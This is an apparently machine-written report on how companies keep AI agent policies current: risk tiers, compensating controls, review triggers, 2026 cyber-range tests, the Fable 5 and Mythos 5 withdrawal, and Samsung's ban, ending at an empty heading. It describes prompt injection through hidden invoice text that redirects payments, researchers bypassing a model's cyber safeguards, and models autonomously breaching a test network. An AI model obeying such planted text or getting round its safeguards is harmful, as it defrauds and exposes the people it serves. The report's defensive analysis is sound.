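# How companies keep their policies on AI agents current: watching for change, lifting bans and keeping control of risk

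## What corporate AI policies govern, who decides, and why they go out of date

A corporate AI policy sets out which AI systems a company's staff and software may use, for what work, and with what safeguards. Early policies dealt mostly with chatbots, and the main worry was what employees might paste into them. Companies now also have to set rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Agents, the attacks on them and the safeguards around them all change quickly, so a rule that made sense when a company adopted it can become too strict or too lax within months.

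### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

An AI agent differs from a chatbot in having tools, the connections through which it reads and changes other systems. Both may run on the same language model. When a supplier emails a bill, an agent that pays invoices opens the attachment, reads the amount and bank details, looks up the matching order in the accounting system, decides whether the two agree, and tells the bank to pay. A chatbot given the same bill can report the total or draft a query to the supplier, but a clerk has to make the payment. That gives the clerk a chance to notice if the chatbot has misread a digit, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already paid the supplier.

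How much harm such an agent could do depends largely on two properties. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls them action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do. For example, an agent that can read the ledger but not write to it cannot corrupt it. Autonomy is how far the agent chooses its own steps instead of following a fixed procedure or waiting for a person's approval. Reversibility matters too. A company can move a meeting that an agent booked on the wrong day, but it may never recover a payment sent by mistake.

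This is why a sensible policy sets rules for classes of agents, such as "agents that can move money", grouped by what they can do or reach rather than by product name. A rule about one named product doesn't cover competing products, and it treats a read-only installation of that product the same as one that holds the company's bank credentials.

### Forbidden, allowed with safeguards, freely allowed

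For each class, a company usually lets the agent act alone, requires a person's approval, or forbids the agent to act. Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose practice IMDA describes, uses all three for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, scored as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample of its decisions every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software to live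 systems.

A ban is a rule that forbids a product or a class of agents, with or without stated conditions for lifting it. Companies commonly soften bans with exceptions and pilots. An exception is written permission to depart from the policy within a limited scope and for a limited time. A pilot is a limited trial whose results inform a wider decision. A drawback of bans is that employees who find a forbidden tool useful may keep using it privately. Shadow AI is the term for AI tools that employees use for work without the company's approval, and so without its logs or safeguards.

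### Safeguards, and the risk they leave

The middle answer, allowed with safeguards, takes the most work to get right. It is hard for the invoice agent because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent obeys the attacker. A fraudster could send a bill with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it, and a language model can't reliably tell the company's instructions from text that merely looks like instructions. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested a version of this attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen. IMDA reports that harmful instructions planted in a chatbot's replies sometimes led the agent to visit whatever web address they named. Defences reduce the danger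 but don't remove it.

One response is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. In a sandbox, the invoice agent would work on a copy of the ledger with a dummy bank connection, so a hidden instruction could at worst trigger a payment that moves no money. This is a good way to test the agent but unsuitable for live use, because an agent that pays bills needs at least one real connection to the bank.

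So the company adds compensating controls, which are safeguards that make a risky use acceptable. For the invoice agent, these might be a ceiling on each payment, a list of approved supplier accounts, and a rule that a clerk telephones the supplier before anyone changes its bank details. Hidden text in something the agent reads can lead it to ignore a ceiling written only in its instructions, but the agent still can't exceed a ceiling that the payment system enforces. IMDA advises companies to prefer enforced controls for higher-risk actions.

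Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, tightly limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside those limits. The agent receives only reference codes, not salaries or account numbers, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing those details. The design looks sound, though Terminal 3 sells such privacy infrastructure and IMDA gives no figures for errors or attempted fraud.

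Human approval is the compensating control companies choose most readily, but it tends to become less effective over time. People who have approved several hundred correct payments stop reading the next one closely, a habit known as automation bias. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. If they almost never reject or change a proposal, or take only moments to decide, their approval may be mostly a formality.

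The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. Suppose fraudsters get two forged invoices a month past the agent, and the ceiling on a payment is $5,000. The company can lose up to $10,000 a month. If the telephone rule catches one of the two invoices, the company can still lose up to $5,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk appetite, the amount of expected harm or loss that a board has agreed to accept. The agent may run if the appetite for payment fraud is $8,000 a month, but if it is $3,000, someone would first have to lower the ceiling or find a better check.

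*AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for much the same comparison, in which a company should show that a system's residual risk does not exceed its risk tolerance. The comparison is hard to calculate in practice because few harms are as easy to price as a stolen payment. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance meant to help by having a company express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with the company's other risks.

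### Who decides

Several groups share these decisions. Directors set the risk appetite and the broad limits. Below them is usually a governance board, which may go by another name, with authority to allow, restrict or forbid uses of AI. For the invoice agent, its members might be the finance chief, the head of security, a lawyer and someone from operations. Security staff attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Lawyers read the vendor's contract and work out who bears the loss if a payment goes to the wrong place. The agent's owner, here perhaps the head of accounts payable, is responsible for its daily use.

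According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides the work in roughly this way for a system that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the business needs it and remains accountable for it, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the unit that built the system watches for changes in the underlying model. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades agents on five levels of agency and varies its review accordingly. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle get a formal impact assessment, and those at the highest go to the company's senior technical reviewers.

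An agent's owner knows the most about it but also gains the most from keeping it, so the owner should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. NIST asks companies to include independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, in regular assessments. It also places responsibility for decisions about AI risk with executive leadership.

US company law also sets a minimum duty of oversight for directors. The leading case is *Caremark*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 1996 after a health care company had paid about $250 million over its employees' breaches of health care law. The court reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors fail in this duty if they put no reporting system in place, or if they have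 one and knowingly ignore the problems reported through it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no board-level system for overseeing food safety, the central risk of the business. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers owe oversight duties too.

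Directors can meet this standard easily, and plaintiffs seldom win because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed similar claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, declining to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight. None of these cases concerned AI agents, but by analogy, directors who knowingly accept some payment fraud and then suffer it are in a much stronger legal position than directors who never arranged to hear about it, or who heard of a run of diverted payments and did nothing. *Caremark* doesn't require anyone to forbid or allow agents, but it gives directors a reason to want to hear when a risk changes.

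### What the standards ask about review

A scheduled review of a policy takes place on a fixed date, while a triggered review starts when a named event occurs, such as an incident or the release of a new model. Three widely used texts call for one or both, but none sets the number of months between reviews.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. Its provision on review, Govern 1.5, calls for companies to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of their risk management, name who is responsible, and decide for themselves how often to carry out the review. In December NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use for AI.

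ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that companies can seek certification against, has firmer requirements. A certified company must repeat its AI risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and its top management must review the whole AI management system at planned intervals. In a table matching its own framework to the standard's final draft, NIST pairs Govern 1.5 with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment.

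Singapore's framework is the only one of the three written specifically for agents, and it has moved fastest. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, dates the first version to 22 January. By 20 May IMDA had issued version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and it amended that version on 5 June. The additions included advice that companies define what triggers a review: a new model or tool, a shift in the business, odd or worsening behaviour, or a change in the law. The advice also says to match the review to the stakes. Rewording an agent's instructions might need only a light check, a new model or more autonomy may call for a full governance review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately.

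OCC (2026), a document from the US regulator of national banks, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including for payments. The framework has sections on permitted use and risk tiers.

The triggers that IMDA lists mostly concern agents already in use, where a new model or an unusual payment will show up in the logs. A banned agent produces no logs, so nothing prompts the company to reconsider the ban. The ban can remain for years after the reasons for it no longer apply, unless someone has put a date on it or written down what would end it.

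### Four ways a policy goes stale

**Agents become more capable.** This can be a reason to loosen a policy or to tighten it. A better model may spot forged invoices that the old one paid, which is a reason to raise the payment ceiling. But more capable agents often have greater reach. An agent that can operate a computer through its screen is no longer confined to the one payment tool the company built for it; as IMDA notes, it can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser. People also supervise a reliable agent less carefully. Some policies therefore set a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Companies need to test whether a given improvement justifies loosening or tightening the policy, because a higher score on a general benchmark is not enough to tell.

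**Safeguards improve.** Better safeguards are a reason to loosen a policy, because the same agent now carries less residual risk. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its staff two AI coding agents in October 2025 but kept them away from critical systems and barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It then built central logging, a list of approved connections and a contained environment for using them, and had testers attack the result. GovTech relaxed its rules because it had built and tested these protections. IMDA reports that it is now opening approved connections one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma, and extending the agents to developers in other agencies. It has also let users choose sandboxes in which an agent can run some commands without asking permission each time.

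**Attackers improve.** New attacks can be a reason to tighten a policy even if nobody has changed the agent. An invoice agent that resisted every known trick in March may fall for a new one in September, with the same model, tools and ceiling. In November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them, which focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks specific to them. Tests run before an attack became known are weak evidence of how an agent will handle it. Companies can most easily miss this kind of change because the news comes from outside.

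**Approved software gains agent features.** Suppose a company approves an accounting package for keeping records, and two years later an update adds an assistant that can pay the bills it files. The product is still on the approved list, but it now belongs to a different class, and nobody has decided to allow that. The remedy is re-authorisation, a fresh decision to permit an agent after it, its tools or its surroundings have changed. MSD has a default rule that gives it time to make this decision. According to IMDA, agent features inside a vendor's software may act only within that vendor's own products until MSD decides otherwise. Under such a rule, the accounting assistant could sort invoices but could not access the company's email or bank.

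These changes often happen together and have opposing effects. The model that makes the invoice agent better at catching forgeries may also help the forgers. General progress in AI is therefore a weak reason to loosen or tighten a policy. A governance board needs to know what changed and whether it affects the reason for its rule.

The same five questions apply to a ban, a relaxation or a reversal: what did the company forbid, what changed, what evidence did the decision-makers use, who decided, and what would reverse the decision? We can answer them fairly well for Dayos's ban on agents making security changes. Its scope is clear, and it is based on the scores for severity and reversibility. Dayos has said it would reconsider once better safeguards have proved reliable in real use, such as several agents checking one another's work and alarms that catch odd behaviour as it happens. IMDA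 does not record who at Dayos would decide this, or how much proof would be enough.

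## Watching for outside change: cyber test results and a sudden model withdrawal in 2026

A company can learn about most changes to its own agents from its logs, its staff and its suppliers' release notes. But these sources don't cover what attackers' tools can now do or what a government is about to forbid. In 2026, policies that had looked reasonable a few months earlier became outdated after two outside events. One was a series of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The other was a US order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer on a Friday evening.

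### The UK network tests

AISI tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by having them attack simulated ones, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Nobody was defending the network in either test.

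AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The work took five months. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

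The median successful run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage. With GPT-6.2 Astra it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models had an objective and worked out how to reach it without human guidance, doing some original security research in the process.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other advantages. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches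 from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations use cloud services. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

### Which assumptions the result overturns

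Many security policies assume that a small company is not worth a skilled attacker's time. That was reasonable when breaking into a well-defended network took experts days or weeks, but it is much less reasonable now that a model can do it for $168. An attacker would need a model of this class without its safeguards, and few have one today. But the NCSC already sees criminals using cheap, capable open models, so a company would be unwise to assume that models of this class will stay out of most attackers' hands for years.

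A second assumption matters more for agent policies. Companies often treat an agent on the internal network as low-risk if it has no login to anything important. The models in Zero Energy started with network access and no accounts on the company's domain, and they ended up controlling its research systems. The setup error weakens this evidence. Still, a company that relies on internal barriers to contain its agents should test those barriers against a current model, because a test with GPT-5.6 Sol would have given a reassuring result that was out of date within months.

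The result gives no reason to change other rules. Nobody was monitoring the test range, so the result provides little evidence about whether an alert security team would have caught the intrusion, and monitoring may now be more useful than before. A payment limit that the bank enforces still works unless the attacker takes over the system that enforces it, and having a clerk telephone the supplier is still as useful as it was. The result also does not show that an agent with its safeguards on is more likely to misbehave when it processes invoices.

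The NCSC made a similar distinction. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, but that none of the agency's advice is new. The agency wants companies to do the same things faster. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A company could therefore start its review with any rule that allows 30 days to install a security patch.

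### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

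Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. That claim rests on Anthropic's own testing, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

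On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and customers got the model back the next day. Fable 5 returned with a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had approved Fable 5 for coding in June was therefore getting a slightly different product in July and had reason to re-authorise it.

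One early sign from the government was an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June, that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release. *Total Recall*, a note from the research firm Forrester, said that a withdrawal ten days later made the "voluntary" vetting look mandatory. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic, when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

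### What a dependent company needed to have decided

Suppose the invoice agent ran on Fable 5. When the letter reached Anthropic, it was 10:21 p.m. on Friday in London and 5:21 a.m. on Saturday in Singapore. If a payment run was due that weekend, nobody would have convened the governance board first. Someone on duty would have needed to know whether to pause the agent or switch it to another model, and to have the authority to do either.

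The company also needed a list of everything that used the model. This was hard to compile because a supplier's product may use the model without the supplier disclosing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking for alternative names for the model and reviewing the routing rules that determine where a request goes when the first choice fails. It also recommends recording when access stopped and what replaced the model.

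Companies then have to choose a substitute. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advises them to base the choice on the risk of each piece of work rather than accept the supplier's automatic fallback. Some work can move to another approved model, some has to go back to people, and some should stop because it can't tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour.

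For the invoice agent, the company would need to have tested the substitute model on its collection of forged invoices beforehand. Suppose Fable 5 misses two forgeries a month and the substitute misses four. With a $5,000 ceiling on each payment, the possible loss rises from $10,000 a month to $20,000. If the board accepts a possible loss of at most $10,000 a month, the duty manager should cut the ceiling to $2,500 when switching models, and clerks would pay anything larger by hand. A company that has not run the test doesn't know how many forgeries the substitute misses, so the safest course is for clerks to pay all invoices by hand until someone has run it, provided enough clerks still know how.

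A sensible compromise is to pay for a tested second supplier where work cannot stop, such as payroll, and to accept a pause elsewhere. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability", which seems too strong for what happened in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have built much on it, and customers could fall back on older Anthropic models. If the order had covered every Anthropic model, though, only a second supplier would have helped, and a second American supplier might not have given a European company much protection. Marc Warner, who runs the UK AI company Faculty and is Accenture's technology chief, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken the idea of a US cut-off seriously before that weekend.

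### Where warnings come from

Developers are usually the first to know what their models can do. Months before AISI's result, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, which under its safety policy includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The weakness of relying on developers is that they choose the tests and want to sell the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a customer can't tell how closely the tests resemble what real attackers try.

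Independent evaluators can correct for some of this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges and none of its hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard ones. But evaluators usually depend on developers for early access, and they may publish late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and reported on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched it. Artificial tests also have limits. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK government's DSIT and NCSC, warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

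Rankings of models can go out of date even faster. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap. A policy that banned only the top-ranked model would still have allowed others that could match it with that software.

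Security agencies see real attacks, which evaluators don't, but only after the damage has begun. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" that had begun in September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The warning therefore came about three months before the rise began, and the confirmation about two months after. Agencies also have reason to overstate threats, because people blame them more for a missed attack than for a false alarm. But the NCSC tempered its report by adding that the attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses.

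Incident databases are slower still. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, concerns an open-source agent that Meta and other companies banned in early 2026. The OECD marks the entry's summary and classification as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view. Such a database can show whether a type of failure has happened elsewhere, but it misses incidents that companies kept quiet, and its coverage depends on what journalists find interesting.

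Unlike the other sources, regulators can cause the change themselves. Draft guidance gives companies months to prepare, but an order like the one of 12 June gives them no time. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before they act, so a customer could not have predicted the order from any published rule. Birchall suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

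That leaves vendors, both the company's current suppliers and those hoping to become suppliers. A supplier's notice is often the first sign that a product has changed or been withdrawn, so companies should make sure it reaches someone who can act on it. The advice that follows deserves more suspicion because, although the facts may be right, it comes with a sales pitch. The fromIT page that relays the NCSC's warning also advertises security certification from £595, and one of the executives Birchall quotes on Europe's dependence on American technology runs a Finnish cloud provider.

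### How long a fixed review date makes a change wait

Even a timely warning is of little use if nobody acts on it until the next scheduled review. If a company reviews its policy every *T* months and changes arrive evenly over that time, the wait between a change and the next review ranges from almost zero to almost *T* months, with an average of *T*/2. The average wait is six months with annual reviews and about six and a half weeks with quarterly reviews.

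AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, the average wait for an annual review, and by about a quarter in six weeks, the average wait for a quarterly one.

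The table uses the events of 2026 to show how this works. It assumes that quarterly reviews fall on the last day of each quarter and the annual review on 31 December. The last column gives illustrative deadlines for triggered reviews.

| Event in 2026 | Wait for quarterly review | Wait for annual review | Triggered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: a model first beats AISI's small network | 61 to 90 days | 245 to 274 days | 5 working days |
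| 12 June: Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | 202 days | Same evening |
| 1 July: Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter | 91 days | 183 days | Before live use |
| 24 November: NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | 37 days | 37 days | 2 working days |
| 1 December: AISI reports the Zero Energy result | 30 days | 30 days | 5 working days |

A board that meets quarterly would have discussed the withdrawal on 30 June, the day the government lifted the order. One that meets annually would have discussed it half a year later. The waits at the end of the year are short only because the annual review happens to fall then. If it had fallen on 30 November, the Zero Energy result would have waited 364 days.

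Triggered reviews are much faster than scheduled ones, but they only cover events that somebody thought to list and then noticed. Suppose triggers catch 70% of important changes, which the company deals with in a week on average, and the rest wait for the next scheduled review. If scheduled reviews are quarterly, the overall mean wait is under three weeks (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6.5 ≈ 2.7). If they are annual, it is about eight and a half weeks, which is longer than the 6.5 weeks for quarterly reviews with no triggers. Triggers would have to catch nearly 80% of changes for annual reviews with triggers to match quarterly reviews alone. Companies that adopt triggers should therefore keep a quarterly review too, at least for agents that can move money or reach important systems.

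### A trigger list, and how to keep people reading it

A useful trigger names a signal, the rule it might change, the person who must act and a deadline. A company with the invoice agent might start with these six:

| Signal | Rule affected | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator reports that a model has passed an attack test that earlier models failed | Agents' access to the internal network; strength of sandboxes | Head of security | Interim decision in 5 working days, new tests in 30 days |
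| A supplier or government withdraws a model in use | Fallback plan for each affected agent | Duty manager | 1 hour for agents that move money, same day for others |
| A withdrawn model returns, or a supplier changes a model or its safeguards | Permission for each agent that uses it | Agent's owner, with a tester from outside the team | Before live use |
| A security agency reports a rise in attacks that could reach the agent | Payment ceilings; time allowed for patches | Head of security | 2 working days |
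| An approved product gains agent features | The product's class | Software purchasing | Features stay off until someone decides |
| Tests show that a safeguard named in a ban now works | The ban | Board member responsible for the ban | 30 days |

The last row is easy to forget. Companies hear bad news without looking for it, so if their list has no row like this one, they will keep tightening the policy and never loosen it.

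The usual objection is alarm fatigue, in which a list produces so many alerts that people stop reading them and miss the one that matters. The danger is real. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which the head of the NCSC noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. If a company reviewed its policy every time a supplier fixed a security flaw, it would have to hold dozens of reviews every working day for that one piece of software. Patches like these should be handled as routine maintenance.

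One remedy is to add a signal to the list only if someone can say in advance which rule it might change. A new model's high score on a general benchmark would usually not qualify. Another is to make the first step small. The owner spends 15 minutes deciding whether the news affects the reason for the rule, writes down the answer, and calls the board together only if it does, so most alerts should not lead to a meeting.

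The board can then prune the list at each quarterly review. If a trigger has gone off ten times and changed nothing, its wording is probably too broad. A trigger that has never gone off can stay, because keeping it takes almost no effort and it may still prove useful. Before 12 June 2026, for example, "a government withdraws a model in use" would have seemed unnecessary.

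## Samsung's three-year ban on outside AI tools, and Tencent's one-week reversal

Samsung Electronics and the Chinese internet company Tencent both restricted their staff's use of outside AI tools and later reversed the decision. Samsung's ban began in May 2023 and lasted a little over three years. Tencent withdrew its limits eight days after announcing them in November 2026. Samsung feared leaks of trade secrets, while Tencent seems mainly to have wanted staff to use its own model and keep to a budget. The two reversals therefore offer other companies different lessons.

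### Three leaks in under twenty days

Samsung Electronics has two main divisions, one for chips and one for devices such as phones, televisions and appliances. In March 2023 the chip division began to allow ChatGPT. Gizmodo reported that this lifted an earlier ban, which Samsung had imposed for fear of leaks. Leaks began less than 20 days later, according to *Concerns turned into reality* (Jeong, 2023).

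CIO Dive described three cases. One employee pasted faulty source code from a program that handles factory measurements into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked the tool to optimise it. A third transcribed a phone recording of a meeting and asked for minutes. All three were using the tool for the kind of work it is good at, so a general warning to be careful would probably not have stopped them.

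How much harm followed is unclear. Farooqui (2025) wrote that Samsung's code became part of ChatGPT's data sets. But in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, Gordon (2023) reported only that OpenAI's terms at the time let it train on what people typed. Samsung mentioned leaks in its own memo but gave no details.

The chip division responded by capping each prompt at 1,024 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters of English or 340 of Korean. This crude safeguard stopped anyone from pasting a whole source file or meeting transcript at once, but people could still enter a short secret, or a long one in pieces.

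### A temporary ban with no end date

The devices division went further, although the reported leaks had happened in the chip division. On 28 April 2023 it told staff that they could no longer use ChatGPT, Google Bard or Bing's chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work, and that they could not enter company information into such tools outside work. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reported that 65% of respondents to a staff survey saw a security risk in generative AI. Several other large companies, including SK Hynix, had already banned chatbots at work. Samsung's chip division kept limited access in 2023, although later accounts often describe a ban across the whole company.

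Samsung said it imposed the ban because text that staff typed into these services was stored outside the company, which could not retrieve or delete it. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Announces Internal Work Support Solution, Banning ChatGPT Use* reported that the ban would last until Samsung had solved that problem. In the April memo, Samsung called the restriction temporary, pending new security measures, and it stressed this again in a revised memo that it shared with *Fortune* a few days later.

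Samsung's ban was better than many because it stated a reason and a condition for ending. But the published terms included no review date, no person responsible for checking the condition, and no test of whether the new measures were good enough. Quarterly reviews would have given Samsung 12 chances to reconsider the ban before the 2026 trial began.

Samsung first tried to meet the demand for AI itself. In November 2023 it unveiled a family of models called Gauss, and a month later both divisions began giving staff in-house assistants for tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents. The Asia Business Daily's *DX then DS... Samsung Electronics uses generative AI 'Gauss' for work tasks* reported that the chip division had a separate system. An in-house model deals with the storage problem because no data has to leave the company. But staff get only what the company can build, and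 outside models were improving fast.

Samsung then loosened the ban in stages. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Drives Work Innovation Through Employee AI Training* reported that everyone in the devices division had completed two levels of basic AI training by April 2025. In May, Farooqui reported that several Samsung companies had widened access to ChatGPT under stricter security guidelines, mainly for departments that work with AI rather than those that develop products. In June, the devices division started a trial of Cline, a coding agent that can write, change and test software. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces AI Coding Assistant 'Cline' for Developers* reported that Samsung had adapted the open-source version to its own security system. The general restriction on outside chatbots was still in place when the trial began.

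### What the 2026 trial tested

In April and May 2026 Samsung had 2,500 employees in the devices division try ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at work. It surveyed their preferences and assessed how usable and effective the tools were, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. Digital Today reported that in the wider launch, staff would get access only after completing security training.

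Samsung has not published the trial's criteria for success, the error rates of the tools, or the number of times anyone entered something confidential, though it may have collected all of these. The published parts of the design could show only which tools people liked and found useful, not the risk of leaks like those by three employees that led to the 2023 ban.

Samsung also adopted all three services it tested in the trial. It announced the June launch on 26 May, before the trial's second month was over. This suggests the trial helped Samsung decide how to open access more than whether to open it, though the company may have had other results it did not publish.

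Samsung could have tested the original worry by counting how often its software caught source code or meeting records in prompts, comparing the rate before and after training, and setting in advance a rate that would delay the launch. Even a trial with no leaks would only have put an upper limit on how common leaks were.

Samsung opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its devices division on Friday 12 June. Herald Business reported that Samsung still planned to write detailed policies for different jobs and build a security framework. The training requirement was in place from the start, but some other safeguards were evidently unfinished.

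Choosing three suppliers also gave staff a fallback. When the US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 6:21 the next morning, Seoul time, they already had ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Why Samsung lifted the ban

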